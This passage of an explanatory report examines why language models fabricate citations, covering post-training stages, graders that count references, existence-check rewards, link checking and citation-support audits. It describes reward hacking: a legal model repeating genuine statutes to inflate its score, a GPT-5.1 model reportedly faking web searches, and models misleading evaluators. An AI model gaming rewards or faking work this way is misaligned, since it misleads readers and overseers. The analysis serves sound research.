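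The comparison between obscure and unanswerable questions, which motivated the design, gave a different result. The odds of fabrication grew more slowly on unanswerable questions than on well-known ones, by a factor of 0.70 per stage. Together with the factor of 1.09 for obscure questions, this implies that fabrication grew faster on obscure questions than on unanswerable ones. However, the base models already had a high rate of fabrication on unanswerable questions, so that rate may have had less room to rise. Naboulsi mentions this possibility but did not test it.

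### Most of the rise comes before any reward

Most of the increase in fabrication appeared after supervised fine-tuning, when these models had only imitated example answers. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 17 times as high after preference optimisation and still 17 times as high at the final stage. If rewards had taught the models to fabricate, the increase should have appeared at the stages that optimise for judgments of the answers.

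The number of citations per answer, averaged over all four prompts, follows a similar course.

| Series | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.26 | 0.89 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.91 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.09 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 1.31 |

Training a model to imitate example answers can lead it to fabricate citations even without any reward. If the examples contain references, the model learns to include references, but this doesn't teach it which works exist. It then produces realistic-looking references even for questions where it has learned of no real source. Incentives could still play an indirect role if the people who chose the examples preferred well-referenced answers, or if a model already trained by reward wrote the examples. Naboulsi did not examine where the examples came from.

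The preference stage fits the incentive explanation better. This stage trains the model on judgments about which answers are better, and it raised the number of citations per answer by more than half in all three series. That would be expected if the judges, human or model, liked references, as the voters on Search Arena did. But the data contain no measure of what the judgments rewarded, and preference optimisation also changed the answers in other ways. Whatever the final stage, reinforcement learning, rewarded in Tülu 3, it did not noticeably increase citing or fabrication any further.

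### A grader that only sees the surface

Naboulsi also tested whether a grader that doesn't check if sources exist would favour the models that fabricate more. The grader was a simple statistical model that used four features of an answer: the number of citations, whether they followed a standard format, whether the authors looked plausible, and whether the venues looked plausible. Naboulsi trained it on 14,400 answers by Tülu 3, half of them from post-trained models, and then used it to compare 3,600 pairs of answers by OLMo 2, each with one answer from the base model and one from the finished model. It chose the finished model's answer in 85.8% of pairs.

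The preference depended mainly on the number of citations. When both answers had the same number, the rate dropped to 51.6%, barely above chance. Naboulsi concludes that the grader rewards citing more and that a plausible appearance adds almost nothing.

The conclusion about quantity is well supported, but the conclusion about appearance is weaker than the 51.6% figure makes it look. Of the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations, 856 were ties, and the figure counts each tie as half a win. In the other 48 pairs, the grader chose the finished model 38 times and the base model 10 times. Appearance may therefore matter when there are citations to look at, but 48 pairs are too few to say how much. Naboulsi also added this comparison after seeing that the planned one, which allowed a difference of one citation, still included pairs where one side had a citation and the other had none.

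The experiment does not show that any developer used such a grader. Naboulsi describes no human ratings in the grader's training, so the grader is best understood as a stand-in for one that counts sources. The experiment does show that such a grader would have favoured the finished models over the base models. The incentive explanation requires this result, but the result would be the same if the models had learned to cite entirely by imitation.

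### Citing more and fabricating more

Naboulsi measures fabrication per answer, so the rate depends partly on how many references each answer contains. Suppose that each reference a model writes has a 40% chance of being invented, independently of the others. The chance that an answer contains at least one invented reference is then 40% with one reference, 1 − 0.6² = 64% with two, and 1 − 0.6³ = 78% with three. The fabrication rate would nearly double between one reference and three, even though each reference was just as reliable.

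The request for "at least two" citations could work in this way. When Naboulsi adjusted the fifteen-model analysis for the number of citations, the odds ratio comparing how post-trained and base models responded to the request fell from 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no difference. In the uncorrected version, it fell from 3.98 to 1.48. Much of the effect comes from citing more, though some of it remains after the adjustment.

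This does not make the effect spurious, because a reward for the number of references would work by making models cite more. If a fixed share of references is false, the number of false ones rises in proportion, and that alone would harm readers. It remains unclear whether post-training made models more likely to invent a given reference or only more likely to give references. Naboulsi warns that the adjusted odds ratio cannot separate the two, because the request itself changes the number of citations.

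The study cannot show whether rewards teach models to cite real but unsuitable sources. Naboulsi had planned to count unsupporting citations separately and regarded them as the clearer sign of reward hacking, since a model that cites a real work has evidently recalled one. The count was zero, but the language model that judged the citations had no way to report any. Its instructions offered only three verdicts (real, fabricated or unverifiable) and told it not to consider whether the source supported the claim. If a counting reward had filled the answers with genuine but irrelevant papers, the study would have recorded them all as honest.

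### Doing as they are told

The most serious rival explanation is still that post-training makes models more obedient in general, since an obedient model asked for two citations will tend to supply them even if it has to invent them. The request for three paragraphs controls for length but not for obedience. A better control would have asked for another detail that is hard to recall, such as two exact dates, to see whether models invented those as readily. Naboulsi agrees that the study cannot separate obedience from the effect of rewarding citations.

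The results from the prompt that allowed uncertainty fit the same explanation. Across the twelve checkpoints, 67.7% of answers to the bare question contained a citation, compared with 31.9% when the prompt included one more sentence saying that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing. The drop was far larger for some checkpoints than for others.

When the prompt contained only the question, with no instruction to cite, post-trained models fabricated citations in 34.2% of answers and base models in 9.0%. Instruction-following explains this result less easily. The test is imperfect because a question about a particular paper or court case can invite a reference without demanding one, but the result suggests that post-training left the models with a tendency to cite even when not asked. Either imitation or reward could produce that tendency.

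There is also evidence that models fabricate citations through inability, because fabrication has become rarer over several generations of models. Naboulsi cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do*, which quotes Asai, an OpenScholar developer, gives a later comparison. Without internet access, GPT-5 fabricated or muddled half as many citations as GPT-4o but still got 39% of them wrong. The two comparisons used different tests and definitions of an error. They also don't isolate ability, because developers change the data and rewards as well as the model between generations. Naboulsi's own results do not cover any closed models.

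Naboulsi also examined whether a model has information it could use to avoid fabricating citations. He recorded the internal activity of Tülu 3 8B while it processed its own citations, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish real ones from invented ones. Given one of each from questions it had not seen, the probe would rank them correctly about 89% of the time. A probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. The model's internal activity therefore differs between real and invented citations, and the difference does not just reflect how hard the question is, as far as Naboulsi's rough measure of difficulty could show. This does not establish that the model can identify false citations or use the difference to avoid inventing them. Because of limited computing power, Naboulsi ran the test only on a compressed version of the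 smallest model.

### What developers have said about the cause

Developers can see the rewards they use, so their reports could in principle establish what outside researchers have to infer. The closest case concerns an OpenAI model that pretended to search the web. The section on deceptive behaviour in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists a category called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which OpenAI had earlier found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. The section reports how often such behaviour occurs but not what causes it.

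A forum user, Jayjader, quotes an explanation that seems to come from OpenAI's own account of the problem. According to the quoted passage, a training bug accidentally rewarded the model for superficial use of its web tool, so the model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. This accounted for most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after release, according to the same passage.

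If the quotation is accurate, a leading developer has traced a model's faked searches to a reward for using the web tool. That reward has the same structure as presence grading, because it didn't depend on finding anything with the tool. But the source is second-hand, and the model faked searches rather than references. The case makes the incentive explanation more credible without showing that rewards caused any of the fabricated citations that Naboulsi counted.

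Naboulsi cites two studies that point in the same direction, though neither was about citations. In a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their human evaluators, although nobody had trained them to. In a 2026 experiment, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks with exploitable graders and found misaligned behaviour far outside those tasks. A model might therefore learn to invent sources from rewards unrelated to sources.

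### The missing experiment

To test directly whether rewarding citations produces fabricated ones, researchers would start several training runs from the same model, use the same questions in each, and change only the reward. They would then look up every reference. Four runs would be enough to distinguish the main explanations.

| Training run | What earns reward |
|---|---|
| Accuracy only | Correct answers |
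| Counting | Correct answers, plus a point for every reference |
| Checked counting | Correct answers, plus a point for every reference that exists |
| Other instructions | Correct answers, plus a point for following requests unrelated to sources, such as a set number of headings |

If grading models on the presence of citations causes fabrication, the counting run should produce more invented references than the accuracy run, and checked counting should remove most of the difference. If post-training causes fabrication by making models more obedient, the run on other instructions should also fabricate more, at least when a prompt asks for sources. If fabrication rises by the same amount in all four runs, the cause is training in general rather than the citation reward.

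Researchers would need to measure both the number of invented references per answer and the share of references that are invented. Rewarding citation count would raise the number even if it only made the model cite more, but it would also raise the share if it made the model more likely to invent references. The test questions should include some with no real source to find and some that do not ask for sources, so that researchers can tell a habit of citing from following instructions. Researchers should also read a sample of the real sources to see whether they support the claims. The length limit must be high enough to avoid cutting off answers, which may have happened in Sahoo and Shenk's study.

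This is feasible on small models. Sahoo and Shenk's run took about 4.2 hours on a single graphics processor. Testing four rewards with three repeats each would take twelve runs, or about 50 hours, though longer answers would take more time. *ATTRICITE* (2026), another small GRPO study, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find the paper that a scientific passage originally cited. It used 350 training passages and a reward that depended only on whether the model chose the right paper, and an exploratory comparison tried a different reward for retrieving it. The model had to choose among papers it had already retrieved, so it could not invent one. A similar setup in which the model writes its own references, with a counting reward in one run and the reward for the right paper in another, would come close to the missing experiment.

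Checking the citations would probably take more work than training the models. Naboulsi's 43,200 answers contained 40,840 citations, and the automatic catalogue search alone was not accurate enough to classify them. Small models might also respond to rewards differently from large ones, so a positive result would show that rewarding the presence of citations can cause fabrication, but not how much it causes in commercial chatbots. Only the chatbots' developers could measure that, by removing the reward for unchecked references from a real training run and counting the change in fabricated citations.

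## Checking that a source exists, and rewarding it

The most direct remedy for presence grading is to look up every reference and withhold the point when nothing matches. In the leaf example, this removed only the invented article. A program can do the lookup without understanding the answer or the source, so it is practical to run on every answer during training. Any mistakes the program makes then do more harm, because the model learns from them.

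### From a reference to a verdict

Goyal's *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a 2026 Stanford course project, describes one such check in detail. The program, adapted from Diletta Abbonato's *CheckIfExist* (2026), has five steps.

1. It finds the reference list by its heading and splits it into entries.
2. If an entry has a DOI (digital object identifier, a permanent code for a publication), the program looks it up in Crossref, a register of such codes. The reference passes if the registered title matches. If the DOI belongs to a different paper, the reference gets a confidence of 50, which is a fail.
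3. If the entry has no DOI, or the lookup fails, the program searches for the title and authors in Crossref and in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works.
4. It scores each record it finds by how closely it resembles the reference.
5. It accepts the reference if the best record has a confidence of at least 70 and a title similarity above 70 out of 100.

The score in the fourth step is

score = (2t + a) ÷ 3 + y + 0.3j,

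where *t*, *a* and *j* are the similarities of title, authors and journal, each from 0 to 100. The year bonus *y* is 40 for the same year, 15 for a difference of one year and 5 for a difference of two. To compare two titles, the program measures how many characters differ and how many words they share, and uses whichever gives the higher similarity. It caps confidence at 100 for Crossref records and 90 for OpenAlex records.

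A perfect match would score 100 + 40 + 30 = 170 before the cap, so a reference can lose many points and still pass. An unrelated article by the same authors, in the same journal and year, scores 33 + 40 + 30 = 103 even if the titles have nothing in common, and is rejected only because of the separate rule for titles. Authors have no such rule, so a real title with completely wrong authors scores 67 + 40 + 30 = 137 and passes, whereas Naboulsi would count that reference as fabricated. The fabrication rates from the two projects therefore measure slightly different things.

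Goyal tested the program on 47 references known to be real or invented. It accepted none of the invented ones and rejected about 7.7% of the real ones, mostly works with short titles, conference papers and preprints (papers posted online before peer review). The sample was small. The program accepted 35 references, which implies that it wrongly rejected about three and that only about nine of the 47 were invented. A program that accepted a quarter of all invented references would still have a 7.5% chance of rejecting all nine.

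Other programs use the same method with different components. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) uses a language model to split a reference into title, authors, venue and year, then searches a third catalogue, Semantic Scholar, and scores each field. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) presents a toolkit that runs offline in seconds on an ordinary laptop. Speed matters in training because GRPO requires a verdict on every reference in every sampled answer. Goyal stored earlier verdicts for reuse and dropped Semantic Scholar because it slowed training without changing any of the 47 verdicts.

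### Why real sources fail the check

A lookup can find only the works in its catalogues. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) reports the size of this effect in a large set of references that six models supplied for passages in scientific papers. The Dimensions database contained a match for 70.5% of GPT-5.1's references. Another model with web search then examined 100 of the unmatched titles and found that 21 were real works the lookup had missed. The other 79 were invented or were real works with an inaccurate title. If that sample is typical, about 23% of GPT-5.1's references were invented or mistitled, compared with the 29.5% that the lookup alone would suggest.

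In the same audit, only 3 of 100 unmatched titles from Claude-3.5-Haiku, an older model with a match rate of 39.5%, were real works that the check had missed. When a model invents fewer references, real works make up a larger share of those that fail the check, so a check of fixed quality becomes less trustworthy as models improve.

Coverage is worse outside science. Scholarly catalogues do not include American case law, so Naboulsi looked up court cases in CourtListener, a database of court opinions, and recorded cases missing from it as unverifiable instead of fabricated. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a test of AI agents that look for errors in legal citations, 19.9% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The agents could confirm that these cases existed, but not that a quotation appeared on the page cited.

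Errors of detail can also make a real work look invented. Goyal's scoring deducts 25 points for a slightly wrong year, which a good title match can offset. A wrong DOI is more serious. In one of Goyal's examples, a model answered a question about irritable bowel syndrome with eight references, and four failed because the DOI led to a different paper. This is a real fault, since the link takes readers to the wrong place, but the paper named in the reference may still exist.

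Paywalls are a smaller problem for a catalogue lookup, which needs only the public record of the title and authors, than for a program that opens the page. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports an attempt to download the pages at 396,670 web addresses cited by ten models with web search. The download succeeded for 58.3% of them under the websites' rules for automated visitors, but a failed download doesn't mean that the source was fabricated.

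If such errors are random, they add noise to the reward, which mostly slows learning. But if the check consistently rejects conference papers and preprints, GRPO will make the model less likely to cite them, however good they are. Goyal did not measure whether this happened.

### Adding a judge that searches the web

Naboulsi tried to correct the lookup's errors with a second stage. The first stage searched five catalogues for the 40,840 citations and classed 21.7% as real, 42.9% as fabricated and 35.4% as unverifiable. A language model with web search then checked every citation that the lookup had not confirmed. If the model labelled a citation real or fabricated, that label replaced the lookup's; otherwise the lookup's label stood.

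In a sample of 50 citations, the lookup alone matched Naboulsi's hand labels 46% of the time, and the lookup with the judge matched them 96% of the time. The 46% figure makes the lookup seem worse than it is, because the comparison allowed three verdicts and counted calling a real work "unverifiable" as a disagreement. Since 88% of the sample was real, at least 21 of the 27 disagreements must have been over real works that the lookup failed to confirm.

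For the same reason, the 96% is less impressive than it sounds. A program that called every citation real would have scored 88%, only four citations fewer, and chance could explain that gap. Naboulsi therefore labelled 150 more citations, including many fabricated ones. The two-stage check was correct about 72% of the time, after weighting to adjust for how the sample was drawn, compared with 55% for calling everything real. It caught 78% of the fabricated citations. The two samples came from different models, so the drop from 96% to 72% doesn't mean the check got worse.

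The larger sample also showed which verdicts to trust:

- When the judge overruled the lookup and declared a citation real, it was right in 43 of 45 cases.
- When it called a citation fabricated, it was right in 48 of 60.
- When the lookup called a citation real and the judge never saw it, the verdict was right in only 12 of 20.

The last result shows that a match in a catalogue does not settle the question. Goyal's program, by contrast, had a perfect record on invented references, although both samples are tiny and the programs differ. Naboulsi responded by sending 6,852 of the accepted citations to the judge as well. Only Naboulsi labelled citations in either sample, so there is no measure of how often two people would disagree.

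Another weakness was that the judge's standards shifted during the run. Naboulsi put the judge's 31,980 original verdicts in chronological order and found three periods.

| Verdicts | Judged without any checking | Real | Fabricated | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 16,500 | 1.6% | 46.4% | 36.9% | 16.7% |
| Next 7,500 | 12.9% | 37.1% | 49.1% | 13.8% |
| Last 7,980 | 1.1% | 43.2% | 49.8% | 7.1% |

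The mix of models, questions and prompts was nearly the same in each period, so the judge must have changed. In the second period, it more often gave a verdict without checking anything. In the third, it went back to checking but still called about half of the citations fabricated. Naboulsi could not establish why. When the judge reviewed 500 of the earlier citations again, it changed about one verdict in six. In the sample from the first period, the most common change was from unverifiable to fabricated, so much of the shift seems to concern doubtful cases.

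GRPO offers some protection against a judge that becomes stricter over time, because marking down every answer to a question equally leaves the answers' advantages unchanged. The protection fails if the judge becomes stricter about some kinds of source than others. Fabrication rates before and after training are also directly comparable only if the same version of the judge scores both sets of answers.

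### Links that lead nowhere

Chatbots with web search often cite web addresses instead of publications. A program can check an address just by visiting it, but a dead link may point to a real source that has gone offline. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of the web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible.

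To separate the two cases, Rao and colleagues first requested each address. They counted it as broken if the server returned an error or did not respond, but not if the server refused access, since many publishers block automated visitors. They then looked up each broken address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classed the link as stale if the archive had a copy from any date and as hallucinated if it had none.

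They applied this test to ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that had answered the same 100 research questions. Between 5% and 18.5% of each system's links were broken, and between 3% and 13.3% were hallucinated. Both of the highest rates belonged to Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report with more than 100 links on average. OpenAI's deep research mode also had many broken links, at 10.1%, but the archive had copies of about two thirds of them, so only 3.5% of its links were hallucinated. The archive had no copies of the broken links from four OpenAI models with ordinary web search. Rao and colleagues suggest that these models may have written addresses without taking them from search results.

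The true hallucination rates could be higher or lower than the measured ones, although Rao and colleagues describe the measured rates as lower bounds. The archive is incomplete, so a real page that it never saved counts as hallucinated once it goes offline, which raises the measured rate. Other errors lower it. For example, some websites respond to any address with a generic page, which makes an invented address look live.

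They also released urlhealth, a small program that a model can use to test its links while it writes. Three models answered 435 questions with this tool and could replace links that failed.

| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken links without the tool | 16.0% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Stale links with the tool | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Probably hallucinated links with the tool | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
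| Links of unknown status with the tool | 19.7% | 10.3% | 20.2% |

Rao and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of links remained broken for all three models. In their breakdown, however, GPT-5.1's stale and hallucinated links add up to 2.4%, which is still a large improvement. Other links had unknown status, mostly because the pages block programs. The researchers opened 600 such links in a real browser, all from answers written without the tool, and 11% were dead. If the same share of the unknown links in GPT-5.1's answers with the tool were dead, about another 2% of its links were broken.

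A model also has to act on the result of the check. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, used urlhealth but kept proposing links the tool had just flagged, in one case for 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links were not live. Even a model that uses the tool well may replace a dead link with a live one on the wrong subject, since urlhealth does not compare the page with the sentence citing it.

### How often current models invent sources

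How often a current model invents sources depends mostly on where it gets them. The rates below come from different tasks and count different errors, so they show the range but can't be used as a ranking.

| Model and task | What counted as false | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, references for passages in papers | Invented, or real with a wrong title | About 23% |
| GPT-5, orthopaedic examination | Fabricated or misrepresented | One third |
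| ChatGPT-5, questions on orthopaedic guidelines | Fabricated | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, choosing from a supplied list | Not on the list | 0.09% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing from a supplied list | Not on the list | 0.00% |

The examination result is from *Accuracy Is Not Enough* and includes real sources that GPT-5 described wrongly. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that 195 of ChatGPT's 2,736 references were fabricated and fewer than half were correct in every detail. That test used the default version of ChatGPT, which may have searched the web for some answers.

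The last two rows are from *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), in which eleven models selected references from records placed in front of them. None exceeded 1.2%, and the older GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also scored zero. Models therefore rarely fabricate references when they only have to copy from a short list. Web search could come close to this if a program rejected every address that the search had not returned. Rao and colleagues propose a similar constraint. Products did not always work that way. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 93.8% of the pages GPT-4.1 cited to real users came from its search results, as did 92.7% of those GPT-4o cited. The remaining pages may have come from the models' memory.

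There is little evidence about the frontier models of 2026. Rao and colleagues measured their web search rates on models from 2024 and 2025, and newer systems could be better or worse. The title of *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) suggests that the amount of reasoning matters, so one model may have different rates at different levels of reasoning effort.

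Without search, newer models sometimes invent more sources than older ones. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares models from 2026, including DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5, with their 2025 predecessors on mathematical questions without internet access. In all four pairs, the newer model gave more fabricated references per answer, and in three of them several times as many. The newer models also cited much more overall, so the share of references that were fabricated did not rise in every pair.

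*ResearchMath-14K* offers a possible explanation. Developers now often train models with search tools and reward them for basing claims on the sources they find. A model may learn that good answers have references, and keep adding them when it cannot search. If so, even a reward for real, retrieved sources could increase fabrication outside the conditions of training. This is a conjecture, since the comparison did not vary the reward, but the pattern appeared in three unrelated families of models.

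### Rewarding references that exist

Goyal used the existence check as a reward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO. The model had no search tool and had to recall references from memory. It trained on up to 1,479 questions about COVID-19, and Goyal tested it on 40 other medical questions with four answers each. For an answer with *N* references, the reward was

R = (valid references − 2 × invalid references) ÷ N − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation.

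An answer with no references got −1.

The share of references that failed the check fell from 85.5% to 76.7% after 750 training steps. The number of references per answer hardly changed (7.2 before, 7.7 after), but the number of valid references across all 160 answers rose from 168 to 287. The reward improved on 30 of the 40 questions, which would be unlikely by chance. With further training, the failure rate rose again to 79.7%.

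This is progress on a narrow measure, but a reader would barely notice it, because the average answer still contained 5.9 references that failed the check, down from 6.2 before training. A 70-billion-parameter version of the 8-billion-parameter model, without this training, failed on 68.5% of its references, so increasing the model's size helped more than the reward did. Goyal also trained each model with one random seed and chose the best stopping point on the same 40 questions used to report the result, which probably makes the 76.7% look slightly better than it should.

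Some of the improvement may also come from how the check treats DOIs. The share of references with a DOI fell from 54% before training to 14% after. Goyal interprets this as more careful citing, because an invented DOI may belong to a different paper. But the check fails a real paper with the wrong DOI and may pass the same paper with no DOI, so a model could score better by leaving out DOIs, without naming any more real papers. Goyal could measure this effect by removing the DOIs from both sets of answers and checking them again.

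Goyal tested for reward hacking in several ways and found none. The model did not reuse the same few references across questions or repeat references more often within an answer. Goyal also compared the answers that received a positive reward. These averaged 2.5 references before training and 7.5 afterwards, from which Goyal concludes that the model no longer scored well by citing little. Goyal considers this test especially decisive, but it is much weaker than the others because only three of the 160 answers had a positive reward before training and only four did afterwards.

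The trained model cited famous sources more often. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89. When asked how cannabidiol, a compound from cannabis, affects liver enzymes, the original model cited a study on that subject, while the trained model cited better-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Goyal attributes this to a reward that checks whether a source exists but not whether it is relevant. The example is imperfect evidence, because the reward on this question also fell, which implies that fewer of the references passed the check. Still, famous papers are easier to recall, and the reward is no higher for a relevant paper than for a famous one.

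### When citing nothing scores better

The reward has a flaw that simple arithmetic reveals. Let *p* be the share of an answer's references that are valid, and ignore the small term for uncited sentences. Then

R = p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2.

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| All references invalid | −2.00 |
| 14.5% valid, as before training | −1.57 |
| 23.3% valid, as after 750 steps | −1.30 |
| No references | −1.00 |
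| One third valid | −1.00 |
| Two thirds valid | 0.00 |
| All references valid | 1.00 |

The average rewards Goyal reports, −1.564 before training and −1.307 at the best point, agree with the formula. Both are below −1, the reward for citing nothing, so the model would have scored better without references. Goyal set the −1 to discourage answers without references, but it only works for a model that gets more than a third of its references right. The model probably never learned to leave references out because GRPO can reinforce only what the model already writes at least occasionally. If all four sampled answers have references, there is no answer without them to reinforce.

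Changing the penalty for leaving out references would move the threshold without removing the problem. If an answer without references scores *F*, citing gives the higher expected score when 3p − 2 > F, or p > (F + 2)/3. At F = 0, the threshold is two thirds, which is also the confidence level that the formula of Kalai and colleagues gives for a penalty of 2. At F = −2, the model should always cite, since even a list of entirely invented references scores no worse than having none. A low *F* therefore brings back some of the pressure to bluff.

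The formula also does not reward additional valid references, so an answer with one gets almost the full point, as does an answer with ten. A model could memorize one real medical paper, cite it in every answer, and score at least 0.9 each time. Goyal's model did not do this, but a model might learn to in a longer or more varied training run.

### Repeating genuine statutes

A model that found a trick of this kind appears in Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*. They trained Qwen3-8B on Chinese court cases and then used GRPO with several rewards. The main ones scored the legal task itself. An additional one scored whether the statutes cited in the model's reasoning were genuine:

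reward = genuine statute citations ÷ all statute citations,

with zero for an answer that cites no statute. To count as genuine, a citation had to give the right name and number, and the quoted text had to appear in the official version. This is a stricter check than Goyal's because it also covers the wording.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for genuine statutes | 0.542 | 0.934 |
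| Score for applying the right statutes | 0.667 | 0.669 |
| Statute citations per answer | 3.18 | 12.46 |
| Mentions of each correct and relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 |

The citation reward rose by more than two thirds while the score on the legal task hardly changed. The model had learned to cite the same real statutes over and over.

For example, an answer that cites two genuine statutes and one invented statute, each once, scores 2/3, or 0.67. If the model cites one of the genuine statutes nine more times, the score rises to 11/12, or 0.92, but the invented statute would still mislead a reader just as much. Deleting it would earn the full point, but the model would have to recognise which statute is invented. Repetition is easier because the model only needs one statute it can reliably get right.

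Judging by the averages, repetition seems to explain most of the gain. Before GRPO, about 1.5 of the 3.2 citations per answer were false. If that number had stayed the same while the total grew to 12.5, the reward would have been about 0.88. The actual reward was 0.934, which implies that training with this reward also reduced false citations, to about 0.8 per answer. This is a rough estimate because it treats the average of many ratios as the ratio of two averages.

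Counting each statute only once would bring the padded answer back to 0.67, but the model could raise the score to 11/12 again by adding nine different genuine statutes that have nothing to do with the case. Deducting a fixed amount for every invented statute and giving no reward for genuine ones would prevent both kinds of padding from offsetting an invented one. An answer that cites no statutes would then lose nothing, so the incentive to cite would have to come from the reward for the legal task.

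Hu and colleagues' method instead tests the model regularly on separate cases, switches off an additional reward once the test score stops improving, and then returns to the best version of the model so far. The citation reward reached only 0.761, but the model cited 4.27 statutes per answer instead of 12.46, and it scored 0.681 for applying the right statutes. They do not report repeated runs, so the small advantage in applying the right statutes could be due to chance. The difference in statutes cited per answer is much larger and harder to explain that way.

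## Real sources that do not support the sentence citing them

Chatbots with web search seldom need to invent a source, so their main citation problem is probably unsupporting citations, which pass an existence check.

### How a real source can fail a sentence

In the simplest case, the source is on the right subject but does not contain the claim, like the article on sugar maples that never mentions drought. The source's title fits the sentence, so a reader who only glances at the reference will not notice the problem.

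Partial support is harder to judge. Suppose the sentence is "Sugar maples turn earlier in dry years and lose their leaves sooner", and the cited article reports the early colour but not the early leaf fall. Because the citation marker follows the whole sentence, readers will assume the article supports both claims. This is a minor problem if the unsupported claim is common knowledge, but a serious one if it gives the dose of a drug.

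A source can also contradict the sentence, for example by reporting that drought delays the change of colour. A citation is misplaced if its source supports a different sentence in the same answer, as the leaflet on chlorophyll does.

Sometimes it is unclear which claim a source is meant to support. *ALiiCE* (2024), a method for scoring citations placed inside sentences, gives the example of a sentence stating that cups can be made of glass or plastic, with three markers at the end. The markers may apply to both materials or only to plastic. The same three markers would be even harder to match to claims at the end of a six-sentence paragraph. All three sources may be accurate and relevant, but checking the citations would mean reading every source against every sentence.

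### How these errors arise

Many of these errors probably begin with the search, which ranks documents by how closely they match the question. For a question about drought and the autumn colours of sugar maples, an article on those colours can rank highly without mentioning drought. If the model writes a claim about drought from memory and then cites that article, the source is on topic but does not contain the claim. The search can also return off-topic documents. According to *BizSage* (2026), about 40% of the valid citations from one research agent, InternAgent-1.5, came from unrelated fields.

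When a model merges two documents into one sentence, its citation may support only part of that sentence. One document may report that maples turned early in a dry year, and another that they lost their leaves early. If the model combines both claims but cites only the first document, half the sentence is unsupported. If it cites both, they support the whole sentence, though each covers only half.

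Some systems write the answer first, then search for a source for each sentence. The search nearly always finds something, and unless the system can leave a sentence uncited, it cites the closest match even if that source doesn't contain the claim. The system can also place a correct citation one sentence too early or too late. A model may also cite every document the search returned, including those it didn't use.

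Revision can also separate claims from their sources. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) examined research agents that had to revise their own reports. After revision, reports by OpenAI's deep research agent had an average of 11.2 fewer citations and 7.0 fewer supported claims.

A grader that counts citations rewards all of these citations but encourages only some of the errors. Citing every retrieved document raises the count with almost no effort, and so does adding markers to sentences that the model wrote without a source. Merging two documents and citing only one earns less than citing both, so the grader does not explain that error. Putting a marker on the wrong sentence does not change the count. Search engines would return on-topic pages that lack the claim regardless of how the model is graded, though a grader that counts citations does not reward the model for checking whether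 the claim is there. A high rate of unsupporting citations is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a developer used such a grader.

### Swapping two markers

Suppose an answer has three sentences, one each on yellow pigments, red pigments and sugar maples in dry years. Each cites a real source that supports only that sentence. If the citation markers on the second and third sentences are swapped, two of the three citations are misplaced, even though the wording and the reference list are unchanged.

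| Version of the answer | Counting grader | Existence check | All sources against the whole answer | Each source against its sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 points | 3 of 3 | Pass | 3 of 3 |
| Two markers swapped | 3 points | 3 of 3 | Pass | 1 of 3 |
| All three sources on every sentence | 9 points | 9 of 9 | Pass | 3 of 9 |

A whole-answer check tests whether the three sources together support everything in the answer. They do, wherever the markers are, so only a check of individual sentences detects the swap. A grader that counts citations encourages the last version, which earns three times as many points as the original for the same three sources, although two thirds of its citations are wrong.

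*DeepTRACE* (2025), a method for auditing research agents, formalises the sentence-level comparison with two grids. One records which statements cite which sources, and the other records which sources actually support which statements. Its citation accuracy is

accuracy = links that appear in both grids ÷ all citations.

Citation thoroughness is the number of accurate citations divided by the number of links in the support grid. In the method's worked example, four of the seven citations are accurate and the grid has ten links, so accuracy is 4/7 and thoroughness is 4/10. For the version that cites every source on every sentence, accuracy is only 3/9 but thoroughness is 3/3. A grader that rewarded thoroughness alone would therefore encourage a model to cite every source on every sentence.

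### What recent audits found

*Cited but Not Verified* is the broadest recent audit. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC tested 14 models on 130 research questions. They ran each model in a research agent with web search and instructed it to do a minimum amount of searching and to cite sources in a set format. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence citing it, and whether the page supported the facts in that sentence. A language model judged the last two. The table gives results for six of the eleven closed models, including the best and the worst on support.

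| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
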